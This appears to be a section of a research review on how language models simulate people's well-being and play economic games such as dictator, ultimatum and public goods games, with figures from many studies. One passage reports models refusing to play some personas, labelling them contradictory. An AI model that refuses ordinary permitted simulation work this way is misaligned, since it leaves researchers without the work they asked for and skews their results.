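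*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison, on life satisfaction. It gave four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, descriptions of 64,000 people in 64 countries and asked how satisfied each person was with their life, from 1 to 10. Regressions were off by 1.37 points on average, and the models by 1.57 to 1.80. The regressions had an advantage because, unlike the models, they learned from other people's answers to the same question. The result therefore shows that the descriptions contained information the models failed to use, but not that a model is useless where nobody has run a survey.

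The models understated differences between countries. After the researchers adjusted for income, health and other personal facts, differences in satisfaction from the United States ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points in the human data, but mostly stayed within half a point of zero in the models, even though the prompt named the country. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians were much more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, and the models missed this completely. Most of the models also overstated the importance of education, and all four understated the importance of feeling free.

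Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on similar wording. To test this, they gave the models fake research linking invented experiences, such as having a dinosaur companion, to higher or lower life satisfaction. Three of the four models then shifted their predictions smoothly for new phrases whose wording fell between the invented ones. The published version, *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025), advises against using models instead of asking people.

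### A best guess should vary less than people do

Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked for a prediction, and good predictions vary less than the things they predict. In the example above, the best guesses have only 17% of the variance of people's answers. Regressions therefore compress human variation too. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) confirms this in a follow-up with newer models and 93,901 people.

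Powdthavee asked each model to answer "as that person would most likely answer". The spread within income groups was 24% to 60% smaller in the models than in people. But the models mostly reproduced which income groups vary more, and their answers, like people's, varied most among the poorest. The smaller spread is hard to interpret as stereotyping because Powdthavee asked for a single most likely answer.

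A simulation's answers should vary as much as people's, so they can't also be the best individual predictions. A perfect simulation of someone answers like another real person who fits the same description. If the description explains 17% of the variance, two such people's answers correlate at only 0.17, while the best guess correlates with a person's answer at 0.41. To test both spread and individual prediction, a tester can ask for many answers per persona, use single answers to measure spread, and average each persona's answers before computing the correlation.

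This is also why raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, is a poor remedy for compression. Random noise adds spread without adding anything about the person, so the correlation falls:

new correlation = old correlation × old spread / new spread

The invented model has a total spread of 0.22. If its individual-level correlation is 0.30, adding enough noise to raise its within-society spread to the human level of 0.94 would increase its total spread to 0.96 and reduce the correlation to 0.07.

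| Invented example | Between-society spread | Within-society spread | Variance explained by country | Individual-level correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | 0.94 | 12% | 0.77 (ceiling) |
| Model | 0.17 | 0.14 | 60% | 0.30 |
| Same model with added noise | 0.17 | 0.94 | 3% | 0.07 |
| Best guess from facts that explain 17% | 0.35 | 0.22 | 72% | 0.41 |

The last row shows that even the best possible guesses can depend heavily on country, because country is the most informative fact in the description. A high variance share is therefore evidence of stereotyping only if the model was supposed to simulate people, or if the share is higher than a regression on the same facts would give. Best guessing would not explain a reduced spread between societies, because a predictor that knew the country averages would keep that spread in full. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) estimates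 how much spread within countries a best guess would retain, and its survey-trained model retains less than that for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya.

In practice, raising the temperature may not even restore the spread. Wang and colleagues (discussed below) raised GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.4, where it began to write nonsense. Its answers then used as many unusual words and phrases as people's did, but were still less diverse by every other measure.

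A tester can estimate how much of a model's variation is noise by running each persona several times and comparing the variation between personas with the variation between runs of the same persona. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) applies this idea to features of how models introduce themselves in character, such as word variety and hedging, and the scores suggest that much of the variation is sampling noise.

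### Two controls

Shuffling shows whether a match between the model's answers and people's answers could be due to chance. The tester reassigns the model's answers to random people, recomputes the individual-level correlation, and repeats this thousands of times. If almost no shuffle gives a correlation as high as the real pairing does, chance is an unlikely explanation. But shuffling across all countries also breaks the link between answers and country, so a model that reproduced only country averages would pass. Shuffling only within each country is a stricter test, and shuffling only among people of the same country, age group and sex is stricter still.

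*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) includes a test of this kind, with 10,000 shuffles for each set of 75 personas. It checks whether a judge model can tell from the answers which persona produced them. The test is useful, but passing it doesn't show that the answers resemble a real person's, because an exaggerated character may be the easiest to identify.

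The other control uses personas with unusual combinations of traits. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, call these incongruous personas. They used US polling data to find opinions that are unusual in a group, such as support for higher military spending among liberals, and told models to write statements as a member of the group who holds that opinion. Models were 9.7% less likely to express the assigned opinion for these personas than for typical ones, and sometimes expressed the stereotypical opinion instead. The gap was largest in politics, where the success rate fell from 92.5% for typical personas to 75.9% for incongruous ones. The models are old now, but this was an easy version of the test, since the prompt stated the opinion outright. Such people are also common. Among Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative,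 44.5% held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

In a harder version, the model has to work out the unexpected answer. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) gives the example of a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal because they worry about the stability of the power grid. For social preferences, an example could be a charity volunteer who keeps all the money in a dictator game. If testers select people for their surprising answers, however, every method will predict those people badly, including a regression. So it is fairer to choose people whose descriptions contain an unusual combination of facts, and to score the regression on the same people.

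The tester should also count refusals. *The Chameleon's Limit* describes models that refuse to play some personas, labeling them contradictory. Leaving out those personas would make the simulated population more stereotypical than the one the tester asked for.

### Flattening and caricature in what models write

Most of the tests so far need numerical answers, but the worry about stereotypes grew largely out of studies of free text. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed a measure of caricature with two criteria. First, a persona's answers must be distinguishable from those of an unspecified "person", which they tested by training a classifier to tell the two apart. This is not a fault in itself, since groups do differ on some topics. Second, the answers must exaggerate, so that they are more about the persona's identity than about the topic. They measured this by placing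 each answer on a scale between words typical of the topic and words typical of the persona. For example, when GPT-4 wrote about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, it mostly discussed identity.

That study had no human answers to compare with. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models' answers with those of 3,200 people recruited in the United States, across 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Nearly every model's answers varied less than people's for nearly every identity and measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, a hundred answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three.

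Wang and colleagues also asked people to answer as members of groups they did not belong to. For some groups, the models' answers were closer to these imitations than to what members said about themselves. Asked about immigration policy as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The researchers attribute this pattern to the fact that people rarely state their identity when they write, so text that names a group may well be by an outsider. They also argue that training a model to produce likely text discourages unusual answers. Prompting with a name typical of a group, instead of the group's label, brought answers closer to those of Black men and women, though a gap remained, and had less effect for white men and women.

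The models are from 2023 and all the participants were American, so the effect sizes may not carry over to newer models or other populations. The method is still useful because it distinguishes being wrong about a group from portraying its members as too similar.

What a model writes also doesn't reliably predict what it will do. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, had 17 open-weight models play an ultimatum game over 40 euros. The prompt gave the player one of five levels of selfishness, based on a psychological scale called the Dark Factor of Personality. Proposers could split the money evenly or keep 32 euros. The share of even splits fell from 91% at the lowest level to 17% at the highest. Among people who had taken the personality test, it fell from 90% to 34%, so the models exaggerated a real difference.

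Responders decided whether to accept 8 euros out of 40. Their justifications closely followed the level of selfishness in the prompt. As it rose, talk of fairness declined steadily in both roles, and the share of justifications using the word "fairness" fell from 89% to 9%. But the acceptance rate rose from 69% at the lowest level to 92% in the middle, then fell to 75% at the highest. The level of selfishness explained 37% of the variance in proposers' choices and only 4% in responders'. Five of the models accepted every time.

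Averaged over all levels, the models accepted 80% of these offers and people accepted 81%, so comparing only average acceptance rates would have shown a close match. The paper describes the human pattern inconsistently. According to its introduction, more selfish people accept more unfair offers, but in its analysis, human acceptance falls by 76 percentage points from the lowest level to the highest. The models showed neither pattern. When Ferraz and colleagues rewrote the prompts to explain what each level meant for the player's payoff, responders' choices depended more on the level but moved further from human acceptance rates in all five models they tested.

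### When a group average is enough

Many uses don't require a model to tell individuals apart. A researcher piloting a questionnaire may only need to know roughly how a group will answer, and Wang and colleagues accept that models can supplement human participants in pilot studies. A health agency deciding which counties to visit first needs a good ranking, even if the overall level is wrong.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that a model can estimate what a group thinks better than a single human annotator and about as well as a small crowd, because individual annotators are noisy. It still favors human annotators for close-knit groups about which the model has little information or mostly stereotypes. Researchers can also correct a model's averages with some human data. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports unbiased population estimates from a US nutrition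 survey, although predicting any one person's answer remained very difficult.

This is a good reply when the decision depends on an average, but many decisions about sharing and fairness depend on how people vary around it. Under Fehr and Schmidt's rough distribution for the ultimatum game, the smallest share that responders accept averages about 22%, but 70% of responders want at least 25%. A model that gave every responder the average would predict that everyone accepts an offer of 23%, when 70% would reject it.

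## Measuring how a model plays with no persona

Before testing whether a persona changes a model's choices in the right way, a tester needs to know how the model plays without one. The basic procedure is to describe a game, ask for a decision, and repeat this many times in fresh conversations. The result depends on which games the tester picks, how they word the instructions, and how they summarize the answers.

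### Choosing games and stakes

A single game isn't enough to identify the rule a model follows, because different rules can lead to the same choice. A model that gives away half in the dictator game may be weighing the other player's outcome, or it may split everything evenly in any game. The ultimatum game helps distinguish these two rules. Only a proposer risks rejection, so a player who understands both games should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game.

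In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1, play both games and asked for 150 decisions in each condition. Only five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, generally offered more in the ultimatum game. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more as dictators, even though the other player could not reject the split.

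It also helps to include a game in which selfish and fair players would do the same thing. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026, US Federal Reserve) uses the pie game, in which one player divides money between two accounts and the other chooses which account to take. Even a selfish player should divide the money equally, because the other player will take the larger account. On average, the eight models tested put close to half the money in each account. A model that failed this test would probably have misunderstood the format, and its answers in other games would be weak evidence of its preferences.

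The size of the stake also matters, so a model that resembles people at one stake may not resemble them at another. Polachek and colleagues took their stakes from an experiment in villages in northeast India, where the total ranged from 20 rupees to 20,000 (about 1,600 hours of local wages). The villagers offered a smaller share as the stake grew. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose share fell steadily, and it offered just 2% on average. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) varied the stake in an ultimatum game from $10 to $10,000. Larger stakes lowered the share offered by four of the six models, raised it in Gemma 3 and made no difference to GPT-5 mini.

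### Writing neutral instructions

Polachek and colleagues kept the wording of the Indian experiment to compare models with the villagers. That wording points out that the smallest possible offer would earn the proposer the most, which may be why the villagers offered only 19% on average, about half the usual figure. The prompt also told models to respond "as if you are human", so this isn't quite a test without a persona.

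Under these instructions, average ultimatum offers were 45% for GPT-5.1, 38% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 4% for DeepSeek-R1. Most models offered more when the end of the prompt repeated the request to act human. Mentioning that the proposer already had 493 rupees lowered offers in nine of the ten models, though earlier earnings had no significant effect on the villagers.

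The model's role can matter even more. Cook and colleagues asked models either to play the dictator or to advise the dictator. Llama 4 Scout gave about 45% as a player but recommended giving about 1% as an adviser. In Araujo and Uhlig's study, Llama 3.3 70B offered over 90% of $10 when playing for itself and about 20% when advising a user. How a model shares its own imaginary money is therefore a poor guide to what it will do with a user's money, which is what most AI agents handle.

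The other player's identity also matters. On average, a version of DeepSeek-R1 offered 27 percentage points more to a human than to another AI, while Gemma 3 offered humans 24 points less. The phrase "another player" doesn't specify which is meant, and different models may interpret it differently.

### Repeating the question and varying the wording

A model's answers are partly random, so a tester has to ask each question many times. The tester should also count the discarded answers and record the temperature, which changes the spread of answers. In Polachek and colleagues' ultimatum data, nearly a fifth of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were unusable, and the missing answers may differ from the rest.

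Repeating one prompt a thousand times gives a precise estimate for that prompt only. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, shows how much this can matter. The paper introduces SILICA, a benchmark that ran twelve open-weight models, all small enough for a single consumer graphics card, through five kinds of games while changing one feature of the prompt at a time. (The standard prompt includes a plain persona, so this too is only close to a test without one.)

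One game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Qwen3-14B cooperated in 85% of rounds. When Bin Tareaf listed the two options in the opposite order, its cooperation fell by 58 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell by 40.

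Most changes of this kind had much smaller effects. Presenting the same information differently significantly changed the results in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content, such as by adding moral language or a self-interested persona, did so in 56 of 111. But the second group includes some changes that researchers might consider neutral, such as asking the model to reason step by step, which reduced Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 points.

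A tester should therefore randomize the order of options and write many versions of the instructions. With W versions and n runs of each, the standard error of the overall average is

standard error = √(between-version variance / W + within-version variance / (W × n))

Suppose a model's average gift varies between versions with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and its answers to any one version vary with a standard deviation of 10. A thousand runs of one version leave a standard error of 15 points, because more runs don't reduce the variation between versions. Splitting the thousand runs evenly across 40 versions lowers the standard error to 2.4 points.

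### How much do models give?

In the dictator role, most of the ten open-weight models that Cook and colleagues tested gave away close to half of the money. Gemma 3 always gave nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually gave little. The amount of money made almost no difference.

This dictator game was unusual, however, because the receiver could reject the offer, in which case the dictator kept everything. Some models reasoned as if they were playing the ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing. Phi 4 defended offering 40% by saying that such offers are "commonly accepted". Gemma 3 explained an offer near zero as "betting you'll accept something rather than nothing". So both the generous and the selfish choices may partly reflect confusion about the rules.

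SILICA compares models with published human averages. A model matches only if the 90% confidence interval for its difference from the human average lies entirely within a margin fixed in advance. This test is better than checking for a significant difference, because noisy data can hide a real gap. With a margin of 5 percentage points, none of the twelve models matched the human average of 28% for dictator gifts, and only Qwen2.5-14B matched the average of 40% for ultimatum offers. The human figures come mostly from WEIRD samples.

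Some models offer more than half. Araujo and Uhlig found these average ultimatum offers across all their prompts:

| Model | Average offer | Smallest share it would accept, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

Neither selfishness nor inequity aversion explains offers above half. The models' responses often gave avoiding rejection as the reason. Mistral, for example, advised a user to keep $1 out of $10 and give $9 to an AI. But the risk of rejection doesn't justify such offers, because no model demanded more than half on average (last column).

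Araujo and Uhlig suggest that training models to be helpful makes them too generous. That is plausible, but the two models that averaged more than half are also the smallest, so poor reasoning could explain much of the result. Poor reasoning explains the 70B Llama less well, given how much it offered other AIs when playing for itself.

### Fitting inequity aversion

Cook and colleagues also fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to the dictator choices. The paper reports its estimates as logarithms and swaps Fehr and Schmidt's two Greek letters, so the table below converts the estimates to ordinary numbers and restores the original notation. Gemma 3 is missing because its answers never varied.

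| Model | β (dislike of having more) | α (dislike of having less) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 |
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 |

Cook and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that puts both parameters between 0.4 and 0.5 for people. Nearly all the models are far above that range, and most have a β above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt considered implausible for people.

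The size of the gap means little, though. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts a gift of exactly half for any β above 0.5, so Cook and colleagues add random noise of size λ to explain why gifts vary. The logarithm of a gift's probability then falls in a straight line on either side of half, with a slope of (2β − 1)/λ below half and (2α + 1)/λ above it. The data are enough to estimate these two slopes, but not the three unknowns α, β and λ. For example, β = 1.5, α = 2 and λ = 0.3 predict the same distribution of gifts as β = 1, α = 0.75 and λ = 0.15.

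The gifts do show whether β is above 0.5, because if it were lower, the most likely gift would be zero. β is above 0.5 for most of these models, while the human average is below 0.5. The gifts therefore support the finding that these models dislike being ahead more than people do, but not the exact estimates.

Estimating α requires responders' decisions. If s is the smallest share a responder accepts, Fehr and Schmidt's rule gives α = s/(1 − 2s). With the averages in Araujo and Uhlig's table, α is about 0.12 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.15 for Gemma 3 and 0.25 for DeepSeek-R1, all below the usual human estimates. For Llama 3.2 3B it is 1.3. These figures are rough because each average combines several prompts. Still, they suggest that some models are less averse to being behind than people are, so it is too broad to conclude that models are more averse to inequality than people.

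### Cooperation over several rounds

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest in early 2026. They played similarly in coordination games and auctions but very differently in games of cooperation. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 48%, Gemini 3 Pro 56% and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. People cooperate in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

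The models also differed in the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% for people. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. An average over all rounds would hide this difference.

A cooperation rate also depends on the opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. Its overall rate was 71.5%, so its opponents must have cooperated in roughly three quarters of rounds, and its rate would have been much lower against opponents that defected more often. Comparisons between the strongest models and the cheaper ones are rough, because the strongest played only against fixed strategies, with one trial per combination, while the cheaper models also played each other.

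Affonso also found large changes between generations. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time and its successor, GPT-5 Mini, only 6%. A company that upgraded expecting the same behavior would see defection nearly double, from 50% to 94%, not increase 33-fold as the paper says.

Public goods games show a similar gap between how models start and how they continue. In SILICA, eight of the eleven models with enough data came within 10 percentage points of the human first-round average, which is about half of what players have. By the tenth round, none of the models were that close to the human average. People usually contribute less over time, but seven models contributed more at the end than at the start, three stayed level and one contributed less. A simple program, which contributes more when others do, lowered its contributions from 48% to 7%, much as people do.

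Even in the first round, only the averages match. Qwen3-14B's groups contributed exactly half in every run, while some people contribute everything and others nothing.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that some models trained to reason at length contribute little to a shared pot. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups. The game multiplied each group's pot by 1.6 and split it equally among the group's members. In one of the groups, members could then spend extra tokens to reward or punish each other. The paper counted players who contributed 5 tokens or fewer as free riders.

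| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | not reported | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
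| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The reasoning models, in the last five rows, all contributed less on average than the others. But o3-mini at medium effort had no free riders, so reasoning doesn't always lead to free-riding. These models are also old now. Affonso's data allow a cleaner comparison because they include the same models with and without extended reasoning. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time, and the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash 26.5% and 28.5%. Reasoning made almost no difference there, so the o1 results may have more to do with how OpenAI trained those models.

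### Why punishment is a revealing test

A model may contribute to a shared pot out of a general habit of being agreeable, but to punish, it has to pay to make someone worse off. Punishment also raises contributions only if players punish the right people and those people respond by contributing more. A model that has only learned to be generous could fail at any of these steps.

When punishment was the only sanction available, most models used it, but it didn't help. In SILICA, the median model bought punishment in 97% of runs. Final-round contributions then fell significantly in four of nine models, in one case by 53% of what players had. The models that spent the most on punishment had the largest falls. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished, and their contributions didn't change. Several models already contributed nearly everything without punishment and had little room to rise, which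 makes the comparison with people a little unfair but doesn't explain why contributions fell.

One possible reason is that models punish the wrong players. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that Qwen 2.5 models punished contributors and that the option to punish had no effect on contributions. Many students in Athens and Muscat also punished contributors, but this isn't the textbook pattern that a model would most likely have memorized.

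When models in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study could choose between rewards and punishments, every model rewarded more often than it punished. People in the earlier experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. Llama 3.3 70B contributed about as much as people did but hardly ever punished. That may be sensible, because in that game a reward moves one token from one player to another, while a punishment costs one token and destroys three more. Still, a researcher looking only at contributions would think that Llama and people sustain cooperation in the same way.

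### Has the model memorized the experiment?

Models often recognize these games. While deciding on an ultimatum offer, DeepSeek-R1 recalled that "in many experiments, proposers tend to offer around 30-40%". A tester can ask the model to name the game, but the answer may not help much, because in SILICA, whether a model recognized a game did not predict how it played.

A better check is to change the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour no longer benefits the player. Bin Tareaf wrote a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating was always the better choice, even in the last round. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds, but it defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting at the end is well known in the ordinary game but had no benefit in this one, so the model was probably repeating a pattern it had learned.

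In another version of the ultimatum game, a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points out of 100 instead of nothing, so a responder who cared only about points would reject anything below 40. Bin Tareaf gave responders a fixed set of offers from 10 to 50, because a model that always offers half would otherwise never face a hard choice. Only one of the twelve models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, had the correct threshold. Qwen3-8B accepted all 540 offers, even offers of 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40. In the ordinary game, Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma 2 rejected nearly everything. Average rejection rates don't distinguish such unresponsive models from models with real preferences.

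Qwen3-32B's results are harder to interpret. It had no clear threshold in the ordinary game, but in the changed one it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and above. Bin Tareaf concludes that it had memorized the point at which people typically reject. Inequity aversion could also produce this threshold. If the proposer gets nothing after a rejection, a responder who rejects is 40 points ahead. For a responder with β = 0.2 and α = 0, rejecting is then worth 40 − 0.2 × 40 = 32, so it would also reject 30 and accept 33. Giving the responder 20 or 60 points for a rejection instead of 40 would help distinguish the two explanations. A memorized threshold would stay between 30 and 33, while the inequity-averse responder's would move to 16 or 48.

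### Is there a stable default?

Researchers disagree about whether a model has a default at all, or only a collection of reactions to particular prompts.

There is some evidence that models' default behavior is stable. Cook and colleagues conclude that models have consistent preferences in the dictator game, because their gifts didn't depend on the amount of money and fitted the formula well. Einwiller and colleagues found that swapping one short system prompt for another usually made little difference. In Affonso's study, the four strongest Claude models, which came from two generations, each cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time.

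Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, provide the strongest evidence against it. For each of seven tasks, they wrote 40 descriptions with the same payoffs and gave them to four models. For each model and task, they used the answers to some of the descriptions to fit a regression that predicts choices from the payoffs. They then compared its predictions for a new description with those of a regression fitted to that description. Their measure of the difference ranges from 0 to 1, where 0 means the two regressions are equally useful for every purpose.

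The average was 0.05 for choices between lotteries, but 0.46 for public goods games, 0.48 for ultimatum games and 0.53 for dictator and trust games. So results carried over worst in the games that measure social preferences. Asking models to reason step by step improved results on average but worsened them in the ultimatum game. Dong and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, which did well, but they didn't test it on any game about sharing or trust.

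The differences are less serious than these numbers suggest, because the measure is a worst case and can be large even when the two regressions make only slightly different predictions. On average across the tasks, knowing which description a model had read explained only about 3 more percentage points of the variation in its choices with step-by-step reasoning, and about 8 without it. There was also no human comparison, and people's choices depend on what a game reminds them of too, as with the Orma herders.

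Cook and colleagues' results show that context affects how models play. One test disguised the dictator game as a currency trade. A trader can offer a buyer a discount, and if the buyer refuses, the trader still gets the full market price. A selfish trader would therefore offer no discount, just as a selfish dictator would give nothing. Most models moved towards the selfish choice, and both Llama 4 models gave no discount. The models' explanations suggest that this was partly because the disguise made them less likely to draw on research about the dictator game. But a person who shares generously with strangers might also choose more selfishly in this trade, because nobody expects a trader to give money to a bank.

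Personas had less effect. Cook and colleagues gave seven models 60 descriptions of fictional Americans, including details such as age, job and city. The persona explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's gifts, but only 1% to 6% in the other six models. A typical model kept splitting fairly evenly and changed only its reasons. One playing an accountant, for example, defended a gift of 45% in professional language. Demographics don't predict much about real people's generosity either, so a small effect isn't necessarily a mistake.

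The evidence suggests that many models respond fairly consistently to a particular kind of situation, but no single number describes their generosity across situations. A tester should therefore report a model's default separately for each role and context, and how much it varies with wording. If the model will be used in a product, the test should include that product's system prompt, because a long system prompt can make a model more generous.

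### Where does the generosity come from?

To find out whether generosity comes from pretraining or from later training, a researcher can compare a base model, which has had only pretraining, with the instruction-trained version of the same model. Teo did this with Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using the same public goods game as Herrmann and colleagues. The study also varied the temperature, the numerical precision and the tone of the prompt.

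The instruction-trained versions contributed more in the first round, and this effect was larger than any other setting's. Model size had no significant effect on the first contribution. But the extra training didn't make the models behave like people over time. Swiss students' contributions in the human data fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every size.

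This result supports the idea that later training makes models more generous, but it comes from a single working paper on one family of models. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so some of their low contributions may come from trouble with the task. The comparison also can't separate the effects of different parts of the later training, such as learning from examples and learning from people's ratings.

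Later training doesn't always push in the same direction either. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained heavily on reasoning, gave almost nothing in the dictator game in Polachek and colleagues' study. In Affonso's study, GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated, while the strongest Claude models usually did. Affonso attributes such differences mainly to how each company trains its models after pretraining. But without base versions to compare, we can't rule out differences in pretraining data.

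## Finding whose preferences the default resembles

To find whose preferences a model's default resembles, researchers ask the model and people in many societies the same questions, without naming a country in the model's prompt. They then measure the distance between the model's answers and each society's, and rank the societies from nearest to farthest. Some society always comes first, even if the model resembles none of them, so the distances matter as much as the ranking.

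### Measuring the distance

The simplest measure takes the absolute difference between the model's average answer and the society's on each question, then averages these differences over all questions. It doesn't measure disagreement within a society.

The Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions by measuring the least total movement of answers needed to turn one into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by one option adds 0.1 to the distance. Suppose a question has four ordered options, the model always picks the second, and people split evenly between the second and third. Half of the model's answers must move by one option, so the distance is 0.5. Dividing by 3, the largest possible distance with four options, gives 0.17. Researchers often report one minus this normalized distance as an alignment score, which here is 0.83.

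A correlation across questions, like the pattern correlation across societies, ignores the overall level.

A short calculation shows why the nearest society may still be far away. Suppose a model's answers equal the American averages plus an error on each question, and the errors have nothing to do with how societies differ. Then, averaging squared gaps over many questions, for any society s:

distance²(model, s) ≈ distance²(United States, s) + error²

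If the typical error is 1 point and some other country is 0.4 points from the United States, the model is 1 point from the United States and √(0.16 + 1), or 1.08 points, from the other country. The United States ranks closest, but the model is almost as far from it as from the other country, and the two countries are much closer to each other than to the model. A ranking should therefore include the distances between the human societies.

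A society can also be the nearest only because it is the most extreme. If a model scored 1.5 standard deviations above the world average on altruism and the most altruistic society scored 0.8, that society would rank as the nearest, even though the gap of 0.7 is twice the spread between societies in the Global Preference Survey.

*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) shows another way a ranking can mislead. It compares six models with 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of values. Mongolia was the second-closest match to the open-weight model OLMo-3.1-32B, just behind the United States, although the model has seen almost no Mongolian text. The model's answers and Mongolians' answers were both spread almost evenly across the options.

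| Answers compared with each country's | United States | Mongolia | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.892 | 0.888 | 0.767 |
| An equal share for every option | 0.800 | 0.863 | 0.750 |
| Difference | 0.092 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

Giving every option an equal share would already score 0.863 for Mongolia. The model improves on that by only 0.025, compared with 0.092 for the United States.

The result also depends on whether researchers ask the model to state percentages or read off the probability it assigns to each answer. In the three models for which Liu and colleagues report this comparison, the two methods gave the same most likely answer for only 56% to 68% of questions when the prompt named no group. When asking for percentages, the researchers also told models to rely on their understanding of how humans might respond, so the answers partly measured the model's predictions about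 people in general. When the researchers blended the two kinds of answers, Mongolia fell 11 places on average across the six models, and the Netherlands rose 15.

According to *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), a numeric answer scale without labels at its ends can by itself create apparent differences between countries, because the model has to infer which end is which.

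### The case for a Western default

The best-known early study is *Which Humans?* by Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023). It asked an OpenAI model World Values Survey questions 1,000 times each and compared the answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. Across 262 items, the model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest.

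The researchers also measured how similar the model's answers were to each nation's average answers by correlating the two across the questions. Similarity was lower for nations that differ more culturally from the United States (r = −0.70 between cultural distance and similarity, across 49 nations). The patterns were similar for the questions on trust and on economic values, which are the closest of these items to social preferences.

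But Atari and colleagues also call the model an outlier among human populations, because it stood apart from every nation on two of the main dimensions along which nations' answers vary. The nations closest to the model also varied by task. In one test, the model had to say which two of three things belong together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. Its answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland, who tend to group things by category (hair and beard) instead of by use (hair and shampoo).

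*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar bias, in which models trained mostly on English text favor Western values, especially when the prompt is in English.

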